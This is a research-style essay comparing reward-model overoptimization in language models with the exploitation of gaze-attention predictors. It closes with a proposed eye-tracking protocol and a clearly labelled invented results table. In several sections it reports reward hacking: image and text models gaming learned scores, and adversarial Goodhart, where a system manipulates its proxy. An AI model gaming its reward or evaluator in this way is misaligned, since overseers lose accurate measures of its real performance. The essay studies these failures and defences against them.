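If optimization changes nothing, the KL divergence is 0. With d as its square root, the average gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

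best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast overoptimization cancels it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and bends down more gradually. Its formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite. The two methods have different values of α and β, so a value from one can't be used in the other's formula.

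The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

There is a simple reason for the square root. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to ln n. The gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to d until the proxy's errors get in the way. The exact divergence depends only on n:

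KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 20 kettle posters, this is 3.00 − 0.95 = 2.05, so d is about 1.43. For 1,000 posters, d is about 2.43. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.1:

| Posters compared | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 2.50 (the peak) |

With these values, a designer who only chooses among draft posters will never reach the peak. Comparing more drafts always helps, but comparing 50 times as many increases the gain by only half.

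The conclusion depends heavily on β. If β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which takes only about 150 posters to reach, and the poster picked from 1,000 would be slightly worse than the one picked from 150. Nobody has measured α and β for an attention predictor, so designers can't yet use these formulas to decide when to stop.

### What delays the fall

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance.

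A larger language model, by contrast, gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. If image generators behave similarly, the quality of the attention predictor may matter more than the power of the generator, though the researchers tried only two sizes of language model.

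They found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve and the optimizer learns about it only from comparisons. In this model, the average real gain can't exceed:

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the limit stops rising once n reaches about 5.4pM. The number of drafts worth comparing can therefore grow at most in proportion to the amount of data.

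Aouad and colleagues then tested how gains grow with data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each amount of data, they found the number of answers that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, these peak gains were almost perfectly linear in √(ln M) (R² = 0.992). A line against ln M fitted nearly as well (R² = 0.990), but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

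Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. If gaze data work similarly, a much larger eye-tracking dataset would let designers safely search many more drafts but would increase the real gain only modestly. The researchers left tests with human preferences to future work, so their results, like those of Gao and colleagues, concern a model's judgements.

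Quality can also fall when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. They trained models of three sizes to summarize online posts, with seven different limits on how far each could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with ones written by people. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points, measured by KL divergence. When the limits were loose, the models usually did best after seeing a quarter of the training data.

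The smallest model deteriorated most. With direct training, the language model also serves as the reward model, so this result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that small reward models were easier to exploit, even though it seems to contradict their finding that the size of the language model made little difference.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted their results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

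### Several forms of Goodhart's law

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, only some of which make the real outcome worse.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type. The proxy equals the true value plus an unrelated random error, so selecting for high scores partly selects for large positive errors. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues get the same formula that applied to choosing among posters, σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²), for the share of the predicted gain that is real on average. If the error varies as much as the true value, that share is one half, so a poster with a predicted gain of 15 percentage points would have an average real gain of 7.5 points.

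Under these assumptions, the real gain increases on average with the predicted gain, so regressional Goodhart can make predictions too optimistic but can't make the average outcome fall as optimization pressure rises. It would explain a realised share of about 0.2, as in the 2017 gaze experiment, only if the errors varied about twice as much as the true effects. It could also explain why a few edits backfired, since random errors will sometimes outweigh a small true effect.

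Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart was the main cause of the fall in gold scores. In extremal Goodhart, the optimizer reaches outputs for which the proxy had little or no training data, and a pattern the proxy learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but an optimized model may keep lengthening them well after this stops helping. Similarly, an attention predictor trained on photographs with a moderate amount of text could overrate a poster covered in text.

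In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with the desired result but doesn't cause it. Luminance contrast, the difference between light and dark, is an example for attention. People look more at high-contrast parts of ordinary photographs, partly because important objects tend to have high contrast.

To separate the two, 't Hart, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *Fixations on objects in natural scenes*, changed the contrast of single objects and tracked people's eyes. Raising an object's contrast drew more fixations, but lowering it by 20% or 80% had little effect. A predictor that had learned only that gaze rises and falls with contrast would therefore be right that raising the kettle's contrast draws more gaze, but wrong that lowering the contrast of the woman's face draws less.

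Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system being optimized manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see it because they considered their models too weak for such strategies. They warn that their curves may not hold when it does occur.

An adversarial example isn't always a case of adversarial Goodhart. A program that follows an attention predictor's gradients can find an invisible pattern without representing the predictor as something to deceive, which is closer to extremal Goodhart. But someone who adds such a pattern to a photograph so that an automatic cropping tool keeps the watermark is manipulating the proxy on purpose. An agency could do the same to a client who pays according to a heatmap.

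### Image generators that exploit their scores

The closest studied case in images is reward hacking in text-to-image training, where a generator earns high scores without getting better at what the scores are meant to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning on several rewards, including HPS, a model of people's preferences between pictures; GDino, which used an object detector to check for the requested objects; and ORM, which used a language model to judge whether the picture matched the prompt.

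Each reward mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS raised scores for preference and beauty but lowered those for matching the prompt, while training on GDino or ORM did the reverse. HPS also led to pictures with oversaturated colours, and the other two led to simple scenes built around one object. Training on HPS and GDino together reduced these side effects but didn't remove them. The HPS run's scores collapsed soon after about 1,200 of a planned 3,000 steps.

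Hong and colleagues found the same kinds of flaws with every reward, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see why the rewards hadn't prevented these, they collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one picture flawed and the other sound. HPS scored the sound picture higher in only 108 pairs, just over half. A widely used model of beauty scored the flawed picture higher in 118. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, as expected of a detector that only checks whether objects are present.

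This shows that the rewards fail to penalize such flaws, but not that optimization caused them. The researchers' own flaw detector, which agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, gave about the same scores throughout training, so many of the flaws may have been there from the start.

Their benchmark results also give a more mixed picture than the term "reward hacking" suggests. GPT-4o rated the pictures before and after training on HPS, with these averages:

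| Generator | Matches prompt | Realism | Beauty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Smaller, after | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Larger, before | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Larger, after | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The smaller generator improved on every measure, even realism. The larger one improved only in beauty and became slightly worse overall. Much as with Gao and colleagues' language models, the larger, stronger generator had less to gain from the same imperfect score, and here its small losses on other measures outweighed the gain. But the ratings came from an AI model and were taken only before and after training, so they don't show how human judgements change as optimization increases.

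In human evaluations reported in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training on PickScore, another model of people's preferences, tended to lower image quality. Training on a text-recognition score slightly reduced aesthetic appeal. These studies show that image generators can exploit learned scores, but none of the rewards was an attention predictor, so they don't show how readily generators would exploit a saliency map.

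### Where the two problems match

The main elements of the two problems correspond fairly well:

| | Reward models | Attention predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Desired result | Good answers | Gaze on a chosen object |
| Human data | Choices between answers | Fixations on images |
| Mild optimization | Picking the best of n answers | Picking the best of n drafts |
| Strong optimization | Reinforcement learning | Training an editor, or changing pixels directly |
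| Typical shortcut | Longer answers | Text-like marks, larger objects, blurred backgrounds |
| Effect of rising pressure | Gold score rises, then falls | Unknown for human gaze |

Researchers in both fields use a model because collecting data from people is expensive. Gatys and colleagues give this reason for guiding the search with DeepGaze II instead of human gaze, and Gao and colleagues give it for using a gold model.

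Both kinds of model also discard most of the information they receive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this compression is one of the main causes of reward hacking. A reward model reduces everything people value in an answer to a single number, so a sound proof and a convincing fake can get the same score. If the fake is easier to produce, optimization will favour it. Likewise, if two pictures produce the same saliency scores, the map can't show whether the kettle matters to the scene or merely has the right visual patterns.

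The shortcuts also have a similar origin, since in both cases the optimizer amplified a feature that correlates with success in ordinary data. Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker language models relied more on length, a simple feature that tends to correlate with preferred answers. Scribbled text played much the same role for the image-editing networks of 2017.

In both cases, high accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to what optimization will produce. For two of the three training methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested, a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. The third showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both. Similarly, a predictor's rank on a saliency benchmark may be little help in choosing the one that would produce the best kettle poster. There was a hint of this in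 a 2020 comparison of photo-editing methods, where the method with the smallest predicted gain drew the most gaze.

Penalties for moving away from the starting point have also been disappointing in both fields. When Gao and colleagues penalized KL divergence during reinforcement learning, the effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they caution that other training settings might change this. With direct pixel editing, penalties for changing the photograph still allowed invisible patterns that fooled DeepGaze II.

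### Where they differ

The most useful difference is that researchers can measure gaze directly. An eye tracker records the kettle's share of fixations, so checking an attention predictor doesn't require a gold model. Whether an answer is good, however, is a matter of judgement, and Gao and colleagues point out that even real human labels can differ from what people want.

The two scores also have different limits. Because a saliency map sums to one, raising an object's predicted share always lowers the background's, as Mejjati and colleagues note. If the kettle starts with 10% of the gaze, its share can rise by at most 90 percentage points and fall by at most 10.

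Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve has no lower limit. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it drops below zero once d passes 10 and keeps falling. The kettle's share of gaze can't be negative, so the same formula can't describe it at every level of optimization pressure. The formula might still fit over a limited range, or fit the logarithm of the kettle's odds of getting a fixation, which has no upper or lower limit.

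Something other than gaze might also rise and then fall. Suppose that an optimizer keeps making the kettle on a poster brighter and larger. People may look at it more at every step, while the poster becomes uglier and the client less happy. A reward model is supposed to score everything that makes an answer good, so overoptimization shows up in the quality of the answer. An attention predictor covers only one of the things a client wants, and the others may suffer first.

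Attention optimizers also tend to have more information about the proxy. The best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues used need only the proxy's scores, while the photo-editing systems usually also follow the predictor's gradients. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that this extra information makes gradient methods more prone to reward hacking. If so, the real gain could peak sooner for attention than for language models.

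Finally, optimization pressure has no common scale. The value of d can be calculated for a choice among n posters, because it depends only on n, but not for an edit to one photograph, where there is no distribution of possible pictures to compare before and after. Even among language models, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. They add that a very small but well-aimed change can have a large effect, which is how invisible pixel patterns work.

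"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests the proxy score itself as another measure of optimization pressure. The gold scores from the paper's two optimization methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Researchers could similarly plot measured gain in attention against predicted gain for any editing method. The plot would become hard to read only where the predicted share of attention approaches 100% and can hardly rise further.

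### Has anyone traced human gaze as pressure rises?

Nobody seems to have published such a plot. In the 2017 experiment, the two edits to each photograph usually had opposite aims, so the edited versions don't form a series from mild to strong optimization.

Mejjati and colleagues' editing tool has a slider that moves smoothly between the original photograph and the full edit, but their gaze recordings compare different methods, not different slider positions, so they don't show how gaze changes as the edit gets stronger. In the experiment at Meta, a language model revised advertising text over several rounds, and an early gain shrank under further optimization. However, that decline was measured with a separate model, and the advertisements contained no pictures.

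*Invariance Analysis of Saliency Models versus Human Gaze During Scene Free Viewing* examined photographs distorted in graded steps. Stronger distortions moved gaze further from where people had looked in the originals. The distortions were not optimized toward any target, so there was no intended gain that could rise or fall.

Contrast experiments are a closer parallel, because they change one object and measure how much people look at it. In *Attention in natural scenes*, 't Hart, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) raised or lowered the contrast of animals and vehicles by 5% or 10% and changed the background's contrast in the opposite direction. The eight participants looked more at the objects when the objects' contrast rose relative to the background, but lowering it had little effect. In the group's other study, contrast increases of 75% and 150% also drew people's gaze.

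An earlier experiment, which both studies discuss, suggests how a reversal could happen. When researchers changed the contrast of random patches in pictures of foliage, moderate changes had little effect, but extreme ones attracted gaze whether the contrast went up or down. A patch with almost no contrast probably stood out as an odd grey object. If an optimizer guided by a predictor kept reducing the contrast of part of a poster's background to make it less noticeable, the predicted gaze there might keep falling even after people had started to stare at it.

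That would be full overoptimization, but it is only a possibility. In these experiments, the researchers chose the changes themselves rather than optimizing them against a predictor. The results show that human gaze can respond unevenly to stronger edits, but not that such optimization makes people look more at first and then less.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could edit 24 photographs at eight strengths, from barely changed to as far as the optimizer will go, and record viewers' gaze on each version. If the predictor's errors are only random (regressional) noise, the measured gain should keep rising in proportion to the predicted gain. If extremal errors take over, the measured gain should level off and then fall while the predicted gain continues to rise.

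The study would need 160 people if each version had 20 viewers and each person saw each photograph only once. If it showed each picture for three seconds with a two-second pause, as the 2017 experiment did, each person would spend about two minutes looking at pictures.

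## What makes an attention model harder to exploit?

Developers can train an attention model to resist small changes to an image, compare its predictions with those of other models, retrain it on optimized images, or stop optimizing early. Each of these should make the model harder to exploit, but none rules out exploitation. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and reward models, because hardly anyone has tried these methods on attention models.

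### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it. A program searches for the small change δ that most increases the model's error on a training picture, and the model then learns to give the right answer for the changed picture:

θ_best = argmin E[max L(I + δ, y, θ)], where the size of δ is at most ε

I is the picture, y is the right answer, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and L measures the error. For an attention predictor, y would be people's fixations on the original picture, assuming that a change smaller than ε doesn't move anyone's gaze. A faint pattern would then shift the predicted map less easily, and an optimizer would have to change the kettle poster in ways people could see.

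Nobody seems to have published an attention predictor trained this way. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* explored a less demanding defence, which adds a second adversarial pattern to cancel the first. This helped somewhat against certain attacks that only aimed to make the map wrong, but attacks that aimed to produce a particular map were harder to counter.

Changes optimized to fool image classifiers can also mislead people who see the pictures briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimized changes to fool ten classifiers at once, after blurring the pictures roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes with these changes than with the same changes flipped upside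 down, which were equally strong but no longer fit the picture. When neither label was right, people chose the label the changes targeted more often than chance.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what seem to be the same data, with error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped pattern. Changes of up to 32 of 255 brightness steps were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still named the original object.

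Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. One copy was altered to push classifiers towards "cat", and the other to push them towards something else. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the copy altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A classifier that wasn't used to make the alterations selected it 85.3% of the time. That is 2 points above chance for people and 35 for the classifier, a ratio of about 0.06.

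How much people and networks agree on adversarial images can depend on the experiment's set-up. In 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reported that the agreement was weak, and that it fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and labels.

Adversarial training makes a large difference. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared image changes computed from an ordinary classifier with changes of the same size computed from adversarially trained ones. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine animal categories. The ordinary classifier's changes had almost no effect on their choices. At the largest size, changes from a robust classifier led people to pick a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When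 the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

These changes were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but they were visible. The size limit of 30 is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to an image's 150,528 pixel values. If the changes are spread evenly, each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by about 0.08, or 20 of 255 steps. Changes had to be about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in a similar robust classifier.

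### Where robust training stops helping

Adversarial training covers only small changes to ordinary photographs, but an image generator can produce pictures that differ from them much more. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures that one robust classifier would label, say, a lion and another a race car. Their program adjusted 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, using only the classifiers' scores, not their gradients. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for each of 1,008 pictures.

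On pictures that targeted them, the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other viewers matched people's choices at least 85% of the time. The method didn't force this result, because although two classifiers had to disagree about each picture, one of them could still have matched people's choices nearly every time. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that shared people's categories matched them about 86% to 88% of the time.

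Restricting the search to a generator's settings therefore doesn't make a robust model safe. A better robustness score doesn't seem to help either, since among 17 other robust classifiers, those that resisted attacks better did not match people's choices more often.

All these experiments measured what people reported seeing, not where they looked. In the short presentations, most people had no time to move their eyes. A change that makes a dog look like a cat won't necessarily shift anyone's gaze, because people tend to look at both animals, but a change that makes a patch of wall look like a face probably would.

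Developers could try replacing the recognition network inside a model like DeepGaze II with a robust one and retraining the small readout network. The results suggest that an optimizer might then draw faint faces or letters around the kettle instead of invisible patterns. People might look at these additions, so the realised share should rise, but the additions would be visible on the client's poster.

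### Several predictors instead of one

Averaging the forecasts of several predictors cancels errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as the number of independent evaluators that J real ones are worth:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, which are all assumed to have the same typical size. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

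In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models with separate pretraining were harder to exploit than groups that differed only in their final training, and that both were harder to exploit than single models. Linardos and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they averaged attention predictors to reduce overconfidence. But predictors with different recognition networks are often still trained on the same SALICON mouse data, and an error in that data could remain however many predictors are averaged.

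*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking when the models are unbiased, but warns that models trained from the same base may share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared mistakes in practice, with several kinds of flawed answer exploiting every reward model in a group.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school maths problems, using several models' judgements as the reward instead of known answers. Accuracy improved at first but fell late in training, while the reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

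A designer who treats disagreement between predictors as a warning will miss errors they all share. If four predictors all give the kettle 25% of the gaze, the true share could be 25% or 10%, and the forecasts would look the same. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that evaluators' scores alone can't reveal an error all the evaluators share. Detecting such an error requires an outside measurement, which for attention predictors means measuring people's gaze.

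More complex ways of combining evaluators may not work much better than averaging their scores. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each maths problem. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, or giving the models unequal weights did not pick correct answers reliably more often than a plain average. The average picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models, and it overrated the chosen answers less.

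Another option is to keep one predictor out of the optimization and use it only as a check. In the experiment with lions and race cars, the four target classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on pictures optimized against them, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures optimized against other classifiers. The 17 classifiers that played no part in the optimization matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. A model left out of the optimization therefore avoids many of the errors that an optimizer finds in its target, but it still predicts people's choices much less well than other people do.

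A low forecast from an unseen predictor doesn't prove exploitation either, because predictors sometimes underestimate the effect of edits that work, as they did with recoloured objects.

### Retraining on optimized pictures

A design team could record where people look on optimized posters and add the recordings to the predictor's training data. If a certain texture had raised the predictor's score without drawing anyone's gaze, for example, the predictor could then learn to score that texture lower.

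The closest evidence comes from distorted pictures rather than optimized ones. In *How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?* (2019), Che, Borji and colleagues made 18 distorted versions of each of 100 pictures and recorded ten people's gaze on every version with a laboratory eye tracker. When they retrained four attention predictors, training on mild distortions, such as noise or reduced contrast, improved predictions for distorted pictures. Training on severe distortions, such as cropping, large rotations and strong blur, made predictions worse than training on undistorted pictures did.

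Che and colleagues point out that if distorting a picture changes where people look, the original's gaze map is the wrong label for the distorted version. Optimized posters would have the same problem. If a team saved money by reusing the original poster's gaze map for the edited versions, it would train the predictor to predict that edits never change where people look.

New recordings don't take prohibitively long to collect. Recording ten viewers for each of Che and colleagues' 1,900 pictures takes about 26 hours, with four seconds of viewing and a one-second pause per picture.

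However, retraining corrects only the errors the last optimizer found, and the next one will search for others. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and the model it scores can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots. The team would therefore need fresh gaze recordings after each round. Nobody knows how many rounds it would take before the optimizer found no more errors to exploit, or whether that would ever happen.

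### A critic that keeps learning

*The Image as Its Own Reward* describes a way to retrain a reward model without new human judgements. The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to score highly on the preference model PickScore. They also collected reference pictures they considered good. Whenever the generator's pictures scored higher on average than the reference pictures, they treated this as a sign of reward hacking. They then retrained part of PickScore to score the reference pictures higher and the generated ones lower.

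The new method raised the generator's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 it reached with ordinary training. Twelve evaluators preferred the new method's image quality to that of ordinary training in 70% of comparisons. Compared with the untrained generator, however, the new method still tended to lose image quality while gaining beauty. The reference pictures came from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so the critic may have learned to reward features typical of that generator's images.

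This remedy doesn't transfer easily to attention. The 2017 editing network of Gatys and colleagues already had a critic that kept learning, yet only a fifth to a third of the predicted gain appeared in people's gaze. The critic judged whether patches of a picture looked unedited, which is a poor guide to where people look. Retraining the attention predictor to lower the kettle's score on every generated poster would also penalize posters on which people do look at the kettle, and only gaze recordings can distinguish those posters from the rest.

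The rule for spotting reward hacking may be more useful than the retraining. A design team could collect the gaze shares that similar objects received in eye-tracking studies and investigate any poster whose forecast is higher than all of them. In the 2017 experiment, this check might have flagged DeepGaze II's forecast of an 86% gaze share for one edited dog before anyone tested the image with an eye tracker.

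### Stopping early

Stopping early helps most when the real result rises and then falls, as in the maths training and in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. It helps much less against ordinary random errors. For a search through K candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that the average overstatement of the winner's score is at most:

√(2v ln K)

Here v describes how widely the evaluator's error varies, and the formula leaves out any error that is the same for every candidate. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, v is 4, and the limit is 8.6 points for 10,000 posters and 6.1 points for 100. Searching 100 posters instead of 10,000 therefore reduces the limit by only 29%, and the team also gives up some of the real gain.

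A short random search protects better against rare, huge errors. If one poster in 10,000 has such an error, a random search through 100 posters has only a 1% chance of including one.

It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the predictor's own score usually keeps rising even after the real gain has stopped. A designer working on a poster can save, say, eight versions along the way and stop when the forecast from a second predictor, not used in the optimization, levels off. Choosing among eight versions also optimizes against the second predictor, but only weakly. If the two predictors share an error, though, the second forecast will keep rising too, and only a test on people will show that the real gain has stopped.

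### A test that a design team could run

A design team could run a smaller version of the eight-strength experiment proposed earlier, with a control edit added:

1. Choose 24 posters and outline the target, such as the kettle, on each one before editing.
2. Make five versions of each poster: the original, three optimized versions with mild, medium and strong predicted gains, and a control edit.
3. Divide 100 viewers into five groups and rotate the versions between them, so that everyone sees each poster once and every version has 20 viewers.
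4. Show the posters in random order for three seconds each, without telling viewers what has changed.
5. For each edited version, report the predicted gain, the gain forecast by an unseen predictor, and the measured gain. Also report how much gaze the other parts of the poster lost.

The control shows whether any edit of that size would have had the same effect. For faint pixel patterns, the team can flip the pattern before adding it, as Elsayed and colleagues did. For visible edits, a designer can make changes of similar size without using the predictor.

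Twenty viewers who make nine fixations each provide 180 fixations per version. If the kettle's share rises from 10% to 16%, and the fixations are independent, the standard error of that gain is:

√(0.10 × 0.90/180 + 0.16 × 0.84/180) ≈ 0.035

The standard error for one poster is 3.5 percentage points, so a gain of 6 points could be mostly noise. Averaging over 24 posters reduces the error to about 0.7 points. The real errors will be somewhat larger, because one person's fixations tend to resemble each other and edits work better on some posters than on others. The test can therefore judge an editing method but not a single poster. Reducing the standard error for one poster to 1 point would take about 250 viewers per version.

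Noise in the measurements also makes the predictor's errors on single posters look larger than they are. Afrin and Shihab remove this kind of noise by using two independent measurements. The team can split each version's viewers into two halves and subtract each half's measured gain from the predicted gain. It then calculates how the two differences vary together across posters:

Cov(e + n₁, e + n₂) = Var(e)

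The predictor's error e is the same in both halves, while the noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent and drop out. This requires different people in each half, a separate baseline for each half, and the same rotation in both, with each person seeing the originals of some posters and the edited versions of others. A fault that affects both halves, such as a badly calibrated tracker, remains. The estimate is also rough because there are only 24 posters.

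### Laboratory trackers, phones and crowds

The team can record gaze in three main ways:

| Method | What it records | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker | Place, order and duration of fixations | Viewers must come to the laboratory | Small targets, and what people notice first |
| Phone camera | Estimated gaze over time | Less precise, on a small screen | Large targets and viewers at home |
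| Crowd method with codes | One gaze point per person and picture | Needs many people and gives no durations | Comparing many versions online |

The crowd method is CodeCharts, which Mejjati and colleagues used. Each person would give one gaze point, so matching the 180 gaze points of the laboratory test would take 180 people per version, or 900 for all five. Fewer people might be enough, because points from different people are more independent than several fixations by one person. The team could also remove the picture after half a second instead of three seconds to learn where people look early on.

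Location errors move some of the recorded gaze off the target, which shrinks the measured gain and makes the predictor look worse than it is. Suppose the kettle fills a square, people's fixations spread evenly over it, and the errors in each direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of an eighth of the kettle's width. About 19% of the fixations on the kettle will then be recorded outside it. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the width, about 36% will. To make the comparison fair, the team can blur the predicted map by the same amount before calculating the predicted gain.

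Here is an invented set of results, in percentage points averaged over the 24 posters:

| Version | Predicted gain | Unseen predictor's gain | Measured gain | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control edit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Mild | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 40 | 11 | 4 | 0.10 |

The medium version is the best choice if the client wants only more gaze on the kettle, although its realised share is lower than the mild version's. The mild version does no better than an edit made without the predictor. The unseen predictor would have given the team reason to doubt the 40-point forecast but would still have ranked the strong version first. The drop in measured gain from 6 points to 4 is about two and a half times its standard error if the fixations are independent, so the team should repeat the comparison with more viewers before concluding that stronger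 optimization backfired.
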